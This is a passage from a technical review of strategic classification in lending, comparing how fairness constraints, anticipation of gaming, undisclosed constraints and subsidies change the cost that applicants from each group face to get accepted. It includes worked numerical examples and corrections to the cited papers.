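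The paper sets the baseline, the most accurate threshold, at the score where a person's chance of being qualified equals the population average. This is a slip, because its own derivation puts the threshold where that chance is one half. The two thresholds are the same if half the population is qualified. If most applicants repay, the most accurate threshold is lower than the paper's statement implies, and a constraint is less likely to raise it.

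*Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the work, shows that a higher fair threshold is enough for a reversal even without the single-peak assumptions, which are needed only to rule out reversals when the fair threshold is lower. It also shows that, for selection rates, the fair classifier is more selective only up to some limit on λ, which is zero or less for some populations. Reversals are therefore a danger mainly for moderate constraints, which are meant to keep most of the accuracy. *Partial Fairness Awareness*, a paper on whether to disclose the constraint, restates the result without the condition on selectivity, which makes reversal look like a consequence of every fairness constraint.

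A stricter classifier may also become the more accurate one. Manipulation that leaves qualifications unchanged can only add mistaken acceptances, and a higher threshold reduces their number. Estornell and colleagues proved that when the fair threshold is higher than the baseline threshold, it is also more accurate for at least some manipulation budget. A lender concerned only with accuracy might then have no reason to return to the lower threshold, even if the constraint no longer makes the outcome fairer.

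### What a reversal implies about cost

Estornell and colleagues measure selection and error rates, not the cost of getting accepted. But combining their theorem with the results of Milli and colleagues leads to a conclusion about cost that neither paper states.

Milli and colleagues showed that a group's burden never falls when its threshold rises. With one score and one shared threshold, a fairness reversal happens only if the fair threshold is higher than the baseline. A constraint that produces a reversal therefore can't lower the disadvantaged group's burden, and it raises that burden if anyone in the group scores below the new threshold.

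The burden gap also widens under slightly stronger conditions. For selection rates, Estornell and colleagues assume that the advantaged group is underrepresented, relative to its share of the population, below some score and overrepresented above it. This implies that the disadvantaged group's scores are lower throughout the distribution. Milli and colleagues need that condition to show that the gap grows with the threshold, along with a condition on costs that holds when every point costs the same.

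The burden can rise without a reversal, because it doesn't depend on how far people are willing to raise their scores. In the example, there is no reversal if applicants can raise their scores by only 5 points, but the threshold of 70 still raises the disadvantaged group's burden from 9.2 to 20.1. A lender could therefore find no reversals in its classifier and still have doubled that group's burden.

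Spending would be an even less reliable warning. Suppose acceptance is worth 20, so people will raise their scores by up to 20 points. At a threshold of 58, disadvantaged applicants spend 6.3 on average and 88 percent are accepted. At 70, only 50 percent are accepted, and average spending falls slightly to 6.1 because so many give up. The advantaged group's average rises from 2.7 to 6.8, so it now spends more than the disadvantaged group, although the disadvantaged group's burden is almost twice as high.

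### Changing the weights

Part of this conclusion carries over to classifiers with several features. Estornell and colleagues call a fair classifier more selective if it accepts only people whom the baseline also accepts, and rejects some of the others. Such a classifier accepts no set of features that the baseline rejects, so it cannot lower anyone's minimum cost of being accepted, or either group's burden, whatever the cost function is. The gap between the groups' burdens could still widen or narrow, since the two groups may have relied on different sets of features to be accepted.

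Estornell and colleagues proved that this kind of selectivity also leads to a fairness reversal at some manipulation budget. The result holds whether the cost of manipulation rises with the distance moved or with the improvement in a person's apparent chance of being qualified. But classifiers trained on real data rarely meet the strict definition. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2022), an expanded version of the work, therefore also measures selectivity more loosely, as the share of people whom only the baseline accepts minus the share whom only the fair classifier accepts. A classifier can be more selective in this looser sense and still lower the cost of being accepted for some people.

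Reweighting can also raise the disadvantaged group's burden even as the lender accepts more applicants from that group. The lender in the earlier example gives 2 points for each account in good standing and 6 points for each $1,000 of debt paid off. Disadvantaged applicants gain points by opening accounts, at a cost of half a unit per point, while advantaged applicants pay off debt, at a cost of a third of a unit per point.

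Suppose the disadvantaged group's average score is 10 points lower only because its members have five fewer accounts on average. To narrow the difference in selection rates, the lender cuts the weight on accounts from 2 to 1. It then adjusts the shared threshold to keep accepting 58 percent of the advantaged group. The results below assume that the spread of scores in each group stays the same.

| | Before | After |
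|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged applicants accepted | 21% | 38% |
| Difference in selection rates | 37 points | 20 points |
| Disadvantaged group's average shortfall, counting zero for those accepted | 9.2 points | 5.7 points |
| Its cost per point | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Its burden | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Burden gap | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Disadvantaged applicants now need to gain fewer points, but each point costs them twice as much. The lender reduced the weight on accounts because disadvantaged applicants scored lower on that feature, but opening accounts was also their least costly way to raise their scores. Advantaged applicants are unaffected because they were paying off debt anyway. Judged by selection rates alone, the constraint would look successful, even though the disadvantaged group's average cost of acceptance rose by almost a quarter.

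Conversely, if the lender moves weight toward a feature that disadvantaged applicants can change at low cost, their burden may fall even if their selection rate stays the same. So when a constraint changes the weights, the lender has to estimate each group's cost of changing each feature to tell whether the burden has fallen.

### How often reversals occurred in the experiments

Estornell and colleagues first tested single-feature classifiers on three datasets, used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, whether law students will pass the bar exam, and whether a community has a high crime rate. They used four features from each dataset and three fairness measures, for a total of 36 combinations. The fair threshold was higher than the baseline in 30 of them. In the other six, the baseline was below the peak, the fair classifier accepted everyone, or the groups barely differed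 at any threshold.

If burdens rise with the threshold, a group-blind constraint would have raised the cost of acceptance in five out of six combinations. That share is not a reliable estimate for lenders, since the 36 combinations come from only 12 features, none of which is a credit score. Estornell and colleagues also chose the four crime features partly because the groups differed noticeably on them. At least in the expanded version, they balanced datasets such as the law school data so that half the people had the favorable outcome, which affects where the most accurate threshold falls.

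When classifiers used several features, results differed more between datasets. In 2021, Estornell and colleagues trained logistic regressions, support vector machines and neural networks, and used two methods of fair training, Reductions and GerryFair. Reversals were common in the law school and crime data for every combination of classifier, method and fairness measure, but rare or absent in the recidivism data. The team suspects this is because the features that predict reoffending in those data are less closely related to race, so the people who benefit from manipulation are more representative of the whole population.

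The 2023 version drops the recidivism data and adds three datasets, on income, students' math grades and creditworthiness. It also adds another type of baseline classifier and a third fairness method, EqOdds, which adjusts a classifier's predictions after training. Estornell and colleagues describe reversals as quite common but not universal, and don't give an overall count. In the expanded version, they vary the fairness weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and find that reversals tend to be larger when the fair classifier is more selective, most clearly in the law school and crime data.

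Classifiers with only two features show how the constraint changed each group's selection rate before anyone manipulated.

| Dataset | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men / women) | 63% → 42% | 45% → 39% | 18 → 3 points |
| Crime (white / other communities) | 84% → 62% | 26% → 23% | 58 → 39 points |
| Law school (white / other students) | 64% → 62% | 35% → 51% | 29 → 11 points |

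In the income data, the constraint almost eliminated the difference between men and women, but it did so by rejecting more of both. The share of women who would have to change something to be accepted rose from 55 to 61 percent. Their average burden probably rose too, though it also depends on how far each woman is from acceptance. In the law school example, most of the improvement came from accepting more nonwhite students. More of them would start with no burden, so their average burden probably fell. The fair classifier also stayed fairer over a wide range of manipulation budgets.

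The crime data are harder to interpret as evidence about manipulation because the units are communities, not people. A community counts as white if more than 70 percent of its residents are. It is unclear what it would mean for a community to incur a cost to get a better classification, or who would bear that cost.

The expanded version also compares two ways of applying EqOdds to the law school data. Reversals tend to occur when the method lowers the advantaged group's predicted chances of passing the bar, and tend not to occur when it raises the disadvantaged group's chances. These classifiers use group membership, which applicants can misreport at a cost, so this isn't a test of a group-blind rule. But it suggests that the direction of the adjustment matters even when the dataset and the method stay the same.

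All these experiments assume that a given change has the same cost for both groups. In most of them, the cost is the straight-line distance between a person's old and new features, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. The expanded version reduces the cost of changing categorical features, such as occupation, to a fifth of its usual value, because otherwise almost everyone manipulated only the numerical ones. The cost function thus determined which features people changed, as it did in Keswani and Celis's experiment on income data. If each change had a higher cost for disadvantaged people, fewer of them could get back above a raised threshold, and both the reversals and the burden gap would probably be larger.

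## What happens when the institution anticipates manipulation?

In the cases discussed so far, lenders choose their thresholds as if applicants would keep their original scores. Hu and colleagues study a lender that expects manipulation and knows each group's cost of manipulating, but must apply the same rule to everyone. Their model has no fairness constraint, and a person's original score determines whether she is qualified.

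Suppose everyone who starts with a score of 50 or more is qualified, and acceptance is worth 1. A point costs 0.05 for advantaged applicants, who will therefore climb up to 20 points, and 0.10 for disadvantaged applicants, who will climb up to 10. If all applicants were advantaged, the lender could avoid mistakes by setting its threshold at 70, since only people who start at 50 or above can afford to reach it. If all applicants were disadvantaged, the right threshold would be 60. With one threshold for both groups, the lender makes these mistakes:

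| Shared threshold | Advantaged applicants wrongly accepted | Disadvantaged applicants wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Those who start between 40 and 50 | None |
| 65 | Those who start between 45 and 50 | Those who start between 50 and 55 |
| 70 | None | Those who start between 50 and 60 |

Lowering the threshold below 60 would only add wrongful acceptances, and raising it above 70 would only add wrongful rejections, so the lender stays between 60 and 70 however it weighs the two kinds of mistake. Within that range, its only mistakes are wrongly accepting advantaged applicants and wrongly rejecting disadvantaged ones. Hu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for classifiers with several features, provided costs are linear.

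The threshold the lender chooses within this range can depend on the shape of the cost function. Hu and colleagues analyze a case with two groups of equal size, evenly spread scores, equally serious mistakes, and costs in one group that are a fixed multiple of the other's. With linear costs, every threshold in the range produces the same number of mistakes. If each further point costs more than the last, the lender chooses the top of the range, and all its mistakes are wrongful rejections of disadvantaged applicants. If each further point costs less, the lender chooses the bottom.

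Anticipating manipulation also makes acceptance harder to obtain, because the lender raises its threshold. Suppose a lender that ignored manipulation would set the threshold at 50, and scores average 60 in the advantaged group and 50 in the disadvantaged group, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Raising the threshold to 60 increases the disadvantaged group's burden from 0.40 to 1.08 and the burden gap from 0.36 to 0.88. At a threshold of 70, the burden is 2.01 and the gap is 1.47.

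If the lender could use separate thresholds of 70 and 60, it would make no mistakes, but many qualified people would still have to manipulate to be accepted. In either group, a person who starts at exactly 50 would have to spend as much on manipulation as acceptance is worth. The thresholds keep unqualified people out because only qualified people are willing to do what it takes to reach them. Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs is not a reliable solution. Hu and colleagues show that the lender may respond by raising the threshold so far that both groups end up worse off.

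### When only unqualified people manipulate

*Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) adds statistical parity and equal opportunity to a model of a lender that anticipates manipulation. The lender can set a separate threshold for each group. The paper also models manipulation differently, which affects what its results can show about cost.

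The main example is a student who pays someone else to take an exam. She doesn't know exactly what she or the impostor would score, and the price is fixed in advance, regardless of how many points she gains. More generally, an unqualified person can pay a cost C to replace her score with one drawn at random from the scores of qualified people in her group. C varies randomly from person to person. Each person knows her own cost, but the lender knows only the distribution. Qualified people never manipulate, because they would be paying for a score like the one they already have.

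Without manipulating, an unqualified person has a chance of acceptance equal to the false positive rate (FPR). By manipulating, she raises it to the true positive rate (TPR). If acceptance is worth 1, she manipulates when her cost is no higher than the gain,

$$\Delta(\theta)=\mathrm{TPR}(\theta)-\mathrm{FPR}(\theta),$$

where θ is her group's threshold. The gain is small when the threshold is very low, since she would probably be accepted anyway. It is also small when the threshold is very high, since even a qualified person's score would probably be rejected. It peaks in between, at the score that is equally common among qualified and unqualified people.

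The disadvantaged group from the example on equal opportunity, with average scores of 55 for qualified members and 35 for unqualified ones, illustrates this.

| Threshold | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted without manipulating | Gain from manipulating | Share of unqualified people who manipulate if costs are high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31% | 1% | 30 points | 0% |
| 50 | 69% | 7% | 62 points | 1% |
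| 45 | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 2% |
| 30 | 99% | 69% | 30 points | 0% |

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of unqualified people who manipulate equals the gain, so it peaks at 68 percent. The last column uses Beta(10, 1), a cost distribution from several of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with an average cost of 0.91. With those costs, hardly anyone manipulates at any threshold. How common manipulation is therefore depends largely on the assumed cost distribution.

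### More manipulation can accompany lower costs

Zhang and colleagues measure how many unqualified people manipulate rather than what acceptance costs, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the example on equal opportunity, lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold from 60 to 50 nearly halved its burden. Under Zhang and colleagues' model with evenly spread costs, the same change would raise the share of unqualified members who manipulate from 30 to 62 percent, because they would be much more likely to be accepted with a qualified person's score.

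Burden has no direct equivalent in this model, because no payment guarantees acceptance. But the model does show who gains from a change in the threshold. An unqualified person can expect the better of two payoffs:

$$\max\{\mathrm{FPR}(\theta),\ \mathrm{TPR}(\theta)-C\}.$$

Both payoffs rise when the threshold falls. Qualified people gain too, since more of them are accepted without having to manipulate. A lower threshold therefore never leaves anyone in the group worse off, whether the number of manipulators rises or falls.

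A group's average spending on manipulation always rises and falls with the number of its members who manipulate. When the gain from manipulating grows, people with higher costs start to manipulate and nobody stops. More manipulation therefore means that the group spends more, but not necessarily that its members are worse off.

### How anticipation changes the thresholds

Let α be the share of a group that is qualified, u₊ the lender's profit from accepting a qualified person, and u₋ its loss from accepting an unqualified one. If p(θ) is the share of unqualified people who manipulate, the lender's expected profit per member of the group is

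$$U(\theta)=u_+\,\alpha\,\mathrm{TPR}(\theta)-u_-(1-\alpha)\bigl[\mathrm{FPR}(\theta)+p(\theta)\,\Delta(\theta)\bigr].$$

The last term is the loss due to manipulation. It is largest where the gain from manipulating peaks, so a lender that anticipates manipulation moves its threshold away from that peak.

A lender that anticipates manipulation lowers its threshold for a group if accepting the whole group would be profitable, and raises it if doing so would lose money. Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of group "majority-qualified" and the second "majority-unqualified". When the disadvantaged group is majority-unqualified and the other is majority-qualified, anticipation alone therefore widens the difference in selection rates and in true positive rates.

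Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the credit-score data. They assume a good loan earns as much as a bad loan loses, so a group is majority-qualified if more than half of it repays. They estimate that 76 percent of white people and 34 percent of Black people in the data repay. The table gives the white rate minus the Black rate, in percentage points, before anyone manipulates.

| | Lender ignores manipulation | Lender anticipates it, equal costs | Lender anticipates it, lower costs for Black applicants |
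|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 45 | 61 | 68 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 14 | 36 | 56 |

The last column reverses the usual assumption that manipulation costs Black applicants more. A lender that can use separate thresholds has more reason to be strict with a group that can manipulate at low cost. In this model, higher costs would give Black applicants some protection, because the lender would have fewer manipulators to guard against. Under the shared threshold of Hu and colleagues, higher costs lead to wrongful rejections instead.

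Easier manipulation can also hurt an advantaged group. Hispanic and Black applicants both count as majority-unqualified if a bad loan is assumed to lose twice what a good one earns. As Zhang and colleagues lowered the assumed cost of manipulation for Hispanic applicants, the lender became stricter with them, and their lead over Black applicants shrank and eventually reversed.

### Which group does a constraint encourage?

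Zhang and colleagues then require the lender that anticipates manipulation to satisfy statistical parity or equal opportunity. The constraint still applies to people's scores before they manipulate. Equal true positive rates stay equal after manipulation in this model, because qualified people never manipulate. Selection rates that start equal may diverge, because manipulation gets more unqualified people accepted, and their number can differ between groups.

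A constraint encourages manipulation in a group if it raises the gain from manipulating, and discourages it if it lowers that gain. The gain rises as the threshold moves toward the group's peak and falls as it moves away. If the threshold crosses the peak, it can end up closer to the peak and still leave a smaller gain, because the curve need not be symmetrical.

In the running example, the peak is at 55 for the advantaged group and 45 for the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lender starts with a threshold of 35 for the advantaged group, which is below that group's peak, and 55 for the disadvantaged group, which is above its peak. The table shows two ways of equalizing true positive rates when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The thresholds are illustrative, not the lender's most profitable choices.

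| Thresholds, advantaged / disadvantaged | True positive rates | Unqualified advantaged people who manipulate | Unqualified disadvantaged people who manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 / 55, no constraint | 99.9% / 50% | 16% | 48% |
| 40 / 30 | 99% in both groups | 30% | 30% |
| 50 / 40 | 93% in both groups | 62% | 62% |

With thresholds of 40 and 30, the constraint encourages manipulation in the advantaged group and discourages it in the disadvantaged group, because most of the disadvantaged group's unqualified members no longer need to manipulate. With thresholds of 50 and 40, it encourages manipulation in both groups. The disadvantaged group's members are better off in both cases because their threshold falls.

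Theorems 6.2 to 6.4, which are Theorems 5 and 6 in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, give conditions for each outcome:

- **One group encouraged, the other discouraged.** This happens if one group is majority-qualified, the other is majority-unqualified, and the majority-qualified group is large enough and qualified enough. The lender then barely raises that group's threshold, and the other group's has to fall well past its peak. It also happens if both groups are on the same side of the profit line and one of them is far enough from it.
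- **Both groups encouraged.** This can happen if both groups are majority-qualified or both are majority-unqualified, and manipulation is costly enough to the lender that its profit from at least one group has more than one peak.
- **Both groups discouraged.** This can happen if both groups are on the same side of the profit line and the larger one is close to it. The larger group's threshold starts near its peak and moves slightly away, while the smaller group's threshold crosses its own peak and ends up far enough beyond it.

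These conditions are sufficient but don't cover every case. Parity and equal opportunity can also have different effects. Suppose the score distribution for qualified people is the same in both groups, as is the distribution for unqualified people, and only one group is majority-qualified. Equal opportunity then never discourages both groups, but parity can.

Zhang and colleagues checked the theorems on simulated bell-curve scores. In the experiment where a constraint discouraged manipulation in both groups, the average scores of qualified and unqualified people were 4 points apart in one group and 10 points apart in the other, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Manipulation costs followed the Beta(10, 1) distribution. A bad loan lost twice what a good loan earned, so the lender broke even at a two-thirds repayment rate. Manipulation fell in both groups when the group with the less informative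 scores was large and its repayment rate was only slightly above two-thirds.

### When a constraint raises both thresholds

The thresholds are a better guide to the cost of manipulation than the number of manipulators. Suppose the lender's profit rises until it accepts 90 percent of qualified people in one group and 50 percent in the other, then falls. If it has to accept the same share of qualified people from both groups, it will choose a share between 50 and 90 percent, because above 90 percent it would profit more from both groups by accepting fewer people, and below 50 percent by accepting more. The same reasoning applies if it has to equalize selection rates.

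The disadvantaged group's threshold therefore falls and the advantaged group's rises. Zhang and colleagues prove only that the thresholds move in opposite directions, but which one falls follows from the argument above. In the models where reaching the threshold is costly, this lowers the disadvantaged group's burden and narrows the gap between the groups. These changes are relative to a lender that already used separate thresholds, not a group-blind lender.

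This reasoning fails if the lender's profit has more than one peak, which can happen when the cost of manipulation is low enough. At intermediate thresholds, so many unqualified people manipulate that the lender prefers to be either very lenient or very strict. Zhang and colleagues give two numerical examples with equal opportunity as the constraint. They report how many people manipulate, which is enough to estimate the thresholds.

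| | Threshold | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people who manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient outcome, disadvantaged group | 4.2 → −3.8 | 66% → 100% | 7% → 16% |
| Lenient outcome, advantaged group | −3.5 → −3.8 | 100% → 100% | 8% → 4% |
| Strict outcome, disadvantaged group | −3.5 → 3.3 | 99.8% → 72% | 11% → 14% |
| Strict outcome, advantaged group | −9.0 → 3.3 | 100% → 72% | 13% → 30% |

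In the lenient outcome, manipulation more than doubles in the disadvantaged group, although the constraint benefits its members. In the strict outcome, the constraint harms both groups. Before the constraint, the lender accepted almost every qualified person, and the groups' true positive rates differed by only about a quarter of a percentage point. To equalize the rates exactly, the lender began rejecting more than a quarter of qualified people in each group.

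The lender sets a strict threshold for everyone because this is more profitable than applying either of its original thresholds to both groups. At −3.5, nearly every unqualified member of the advantaged group would manipulate. At −9.0, the lender would accept about nine in ten unqualified members of the disadvantaged group even if none of them manipulated.

So even a lender that can set separate thresholds may respond to a fairness constraint by raising the disadvantaged group's threshold. If people had to raise their scores to reach the threshold, at a cost per point, that group's burden would rise. But the higher threshold depends on requiring exact equality. A constraint that tolerated a difference of half a percentage point would have left both thresholds unchanged.

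### Credit scores with assumed costs

Zhang and colleagues also used the credit-score data to compare manipulation with and without a fairness constraint. They had no data on what manipulation costs, so they tried many cost distributions. When two racial groups had the same costs, a constraint usually encouraged manipulation in one group and discouraged it in the other. For Black and Hispanic applicants, parity encouraged it in both groups when manipulation was very expensive (an average cost of about 0.94). For white and Asian applicants, parity and equal opportunity sometimes had opposite effects on the same group.

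When manipulation costs differed a lot between groups, the constraint encouraged manipulation in the group with lower costs and discouraged it in the group with higher costs. If disadvantaged applicants have the higher costs, fewer of them would manipulate under the constraint. That could be good for them if their threshold fell so far that they no longer needed to manipulate, or bad if it rose so far that manipulating no longer seemed worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues don't report the thresholds for these comparisons, so the results don't show whether the constraint lowered the cost of acceptance.

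A fairness constraint can also protect a lender that fails to anticipate manipulation, if the constraint happens to move the thresholds to where manipulation does less damage. This occurred in one comparison of white and Asian applicants, where equal opportunity raised such a lender's profit measure from 0.024 to 0.034 for Asian applicants and from −0.190 to −0.189 for white applicants.

Assuming that only unqualified people manipulate is restrictive, because many qualified people have low scores. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) allow anyone to manipulate and add the option of improvement, which makes an unqualified person qualified. Improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to raise the score further. Both options have a fixed cost and an uncertain effect, so people far below the threshold may choose neither.

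In simulations based on the credit-score data, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that a constraint could weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the lender ignored how people would respond. A lender that anticipated their responses could satisfy the same constraint and preserve or even strengthen the incentive. But a weaker incentive to improve doesn't imply a higher cost of acceptance, because someone may have less reason to improve if the constraint leads the lender to accept her as she is.

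### Does hiding the constraint raise costs?

All these models assume that people know the threshold they face. *Partial Fairness Awareness* models a lender that adopts a fairness constraint but doesn't disclose it. Applicants then aim for the group-blind threshold, although the real one is lower for the disadvantaged group and higher for the advantaged group. Its Proposition 1 states that hiding the constraint raises manipulation costs for both groups.

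The proof compares two routes. An applicant who knows her group's threshold θ_g moves there directly from her score x. One who doesn't know it first moves to the group-blind threshold θ₀ and then adjusts. By the triangle inequality, a detour can't be shorter than the direct route:

$$c(x,\theta_g)\le c(x,\theta_0)+c(\theta_0,\theta_g).$$

This doesn't establish a higher cost for the advantaged group. If there is a single score and every point costs the same, an advantaged applicant passes the group-blind threshold on the way to the higher one, so stopping there adds no cost. Climbing from 45 to 60 and then to 65 has the same total cost as climbing straight to 65, because both take 20 points.

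The triangle inequality also fails for the squared cost that the paper uses in other proofs. Under that cost, moving from 45 to 65 in one step costs 400 units, while moving to 60 first and then to 65 costs 225 + 25 = 250. Hiding the constraint would then reduce the advantaged applicant's total cost.

The proof overstates a real effect for the disadvantaged group. A disadvantaged applicant at 45 who climbs to 60 when 50 would have been enough wastes 10 points' worth of effort. The proof also counts the effort of moving back from 60 to 50, but she has no reason to move back once the lender has accepted her.

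The proof leaves out people who give up. Suppose the disadvantaged group's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, each point costs 0.10, and acceptance is worth 1. The real threshold is 50, but applicants believe it is 60. Those between 50 and 60 raise their scores although the lender would have accepted them anyway. Those between 40 and 50 could reach the real threshold for less than acceptance is worth, but they don't try because reaching 60 would cost more than 1.

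| | Constraint disclosed | Constraint hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group's burden | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Its average spending | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Share of the group accepted | 84% | 50% |

The burden stays the same because it depends on the real threshold. If people in the disadvantaged group don't know that their threshold has changed, a fairness constraint can therefore lower the group's burden without helping most of the people it was meant to help.

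*Partial Fairness Awareness* also claims that hiding the constraint makes the lender accept fewer qualified people in each group. The proof counts some disadvantaged applicants as wrongly rejected, even though it assumes that all disadvantaged applicants move to the group-blind threshold, which is higher than the one they need. In the example, the losses come from people who give up, whom the proof omits.

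The paper proposes a compromise in which the lender publishes a list of possible constraints without saying which one it uses. Applicants gradually work it out from the lender's decisions. In experiments on three real datasets and one simulated dataset, this led to a smaller difference in selection rates than full disclosure. But in a test of different learning speeds, the difference grew as applicants learned, for example from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40. The paper proves that applicants eventually identify the true constraint, so the compromise may only delay the effects of full disclosure. The paper doesn't report what either group spent in the experiments.

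*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* studies disclosure without a fairness constraint. Each person sees a noisy version of the scoring rule and decides how much to change her features. With a single feature, the result is easy to derive. Suppose each unit of change adds w to a person's score, and changing the feature by d units costs ad²/2. Someone who takes the noisy signal at face value gains, on average,

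$$\frac{w^2-\sigma^2}{2a},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. People with low costs (a small a) gain more when the signal is accurate, but they also lose more when it is poor, because they respond more strongly to it. The gap between the groups closes when σ equals w, at which point neither group gains anything from responding. Both groups do best under full disclosure, although the group with lower costs then benefits more.

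## What reduces the cost gap, and at what price?

All the constraints discussed so far change manipulation costs only as a side effect. Keswani and Celis propose constraining the burden gap itself. The lender looks for the most accurate classifier whose burden gap is at most g. With g = 0, the disadvantaged group's burden may not exceed the other group's.

The lender doesn't need to know anyone's exact costs to do this. It can take the upper bound on the gap from the theorem on selection rates and require that bound to stay within the limit:

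$$M\,q_b s_b-m\,q_a s_a\ \le\ g.$$

If the bound is within the limit, so is the gap. The lender can calculate the rejection rates q and average shortfalls s for any pair of thresholds from its own records, if it knows which group each person belongs to. It also needs m and M, the lowest and highest cost of a point, with separate values for each group if the groups' costs differ. Keswani and Celis suggest estimating these from the behavior of rejected applicants, and acknowledge that errors in the estimates would make the remedy less effective.

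The less the lender knows about costs, the further it must lower the disadvantaged group's threshold to meet the constraint. For the two groups with average scores of 60 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10, suppose the advantaged group's threshold is 60. If every point costs the same, the constraint allows a threshold of 50 for the disadvantaged group, so the lender accepts half of each group. If the lender knows only that no point costs more than twice as much as another, it must lower the threshold to 45 and accept 69 percent of the disadvantaged group. If costs might differ by a factor of 50, the threshold falls to about 30 and the lender accepts 98 percent.

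Keswani and Celis had this problem when they applied the constraint to credit scores with a cost of x′² − x². They took the cost per point to be between 2 and 100, and found that fewer pairs of thresholds satisfied the constraint than with linear costs. The upper figure should be 200, because the last points on the scale cost about that much each. Their bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for thresholds above 50.

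### A sign error in the printed constraint

When every point costs 1, the upper bound equals the gap itself. Written in the longer form of the theorem, with H for the statistical rate, the constraint is

$$-\tau_a H+(\tau_b-\tau_a)\,q_b+E_a-E_b\ \le\ g.$$

Keswani and Celis's printed version for the credit-score experiment has +τ_a H as its first term. They give the cost function's slope as 1, although their theorem requires −1. The other terms still have the correct sign.

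The printed expression equals the burden gap plus 2τ_a H. That extra term is negative when a lender selects the disadvantaged group at a lower rate, which makes the constraint too easy to satisfy. In the Federal Reserve's figures, a shared threshold at the median gives a statistical rate of −0.40 and a burden gap of about 16 percentiles. The printed expression is then about −24, which easily satisfies a limit of zero. But Keswani and Celis report that every pair of thresholds satisfying their constraint had a negative gap, so their code probably used the correct sign. The theorem behind their income experiment also has the correct sign.

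Their general recipe for the constraint omits the selection-rate term. With linear costs, the constraint then limits the sum of the gap and τ_a H. This is safe only if the lender selects the disadvantaged group at least as often as the other group.

### What the constraint achieved

On the credit scores, the most accurate pair of thresholds that satisfied the constraint had an accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.88 without a constraint, and a burden gap of −0.21 points. When Keswani and Celis applied the constraint only to qualified people, accuracy was again 0.86 and the gap was −0.03. Both gaps are just below the limit of zero, which suggests that the lender gives up accuracy to meet the constraint and reduces the gap no further than necessary.

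On the income data, the constraint reduced the average cost gap to 0.04, compared with 1.12 under statistical parity. Accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.84 without the constraint. But equalizing costs meant selecting Black people at a rate 24 percentage points higher than white people.

This difference arises partly because the experiment assumes that every change costs Black people twice as much as white people. To equalize the burdens, the classifier has to make Black people's average distance from acceptance half that of white people, counting those already accepted as zero. If the true costs were equal, the same classifier would leave Black people with half the burden of white people. An institution that adopted this remedy would therefore need much better evidence on costs than the experiment had.

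With credit scores, equalizing costs can require the opposite difference in selection rates. Assuming again that every percentile costs the same, a lender that accepts half of white applicants would equalize costs by accepting only about a third of Black applicants. Parity would also satisfy the constraint, because Black applicants would then face a lower cost than white applicants, making the gap negative. But a lender could still comply if it accepted Black applicants at a lower rate than parity requires to improve accuracy.

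Raising the advantaged group's threshold can satisfy the constraint, just as it can satisfy parity, so the smaller gaps don't show how much the disadvantaged group gained.

### Equal acceptance after manipulation

A lender can also impose fairness on outcomes after people have responded to the classifier. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this constraint, which limits the difference between groups' acceptance rates after manipulation. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* shows how to require equal post-manipulation acceptance rates when choosing thresholds. Such constraints target selection, but they can affect costs more than static parity does.

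Suppose a lender scores applicants from two groups with the same score distribution, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Acceptance is worth 10 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 1 for the advantaged group and 2 for the disadvantaged group. Advantaged applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 10 points, and disadvantaged applicants by up to 5. A shared threshold of 60 satisfies static parity because it gives both groups the same acceptance rate before manipulation, but after manipulation the lender accepts a larger share of the advantaged group. The lender can equalize the final acceptance rates by lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold to 55.

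| | Advantaged, threshold 60 | Disadvantaged, threshold 60 | Disadvantaged, threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted before manipulation | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| Accepted after manipulation | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| Burden | 10.8 | 21.7 | 14.0 |
| Spending | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The constraint cuts the disadvantaged group's burden by about a third and narrows the gap from 10.8 to 3.1. If the qualified people are those who start at 50 or above, the lender also makes no mistakes, so the constraint doesn't reduce its accuracy.

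The remaining gap comes mostly from people who give up. In both groups, the lowest-scoring person accepted starts at 50 and spends 10, the value of acceptance to her. Each point below 50 adds 2 to a disadvantaged person's burden but only 1 to an advantaged person's, which adds 4.0 to the gap. Above 50, disadvantaged people spend less than advantaged people with the same score because their threshold is lower, which reduces the gap by 0.9. The disadvantaged group would seem better off if burden were measured by spending alone.

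A more lenient lender could reverse the gap. With thresholds of 40 and 35, it would end up accepting 98 percent of each group, and the burdens would be 0.8 for the advantaged group and 0.6 for the disadvantaged group.

### When a subsidy leaves both groups worse off

The institution could pay part of the disadvantaged group's manipulation costs instead of changing the threshold. Hu and colleagues study a proportional subsidy, in which the institution pays a share 1 − β of each person's cost and the person pays the remaining β. This targets cost directly, but the institution chooses the subsidy and the threshold together to minimize its mistakes and its spending on the subsidy.

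In the paper's main example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each of two equal-sized groups. Advantaged applicants are qualified at scores of 0.4 and above, and disadvantaged applicants at 0.3 and above. Moving from a score of x to y costs (8√y + y) − (8√x + x) for advantaged applicants and 12√y − 12√x for disadvantaged applicants. Acceptance is worth 1.

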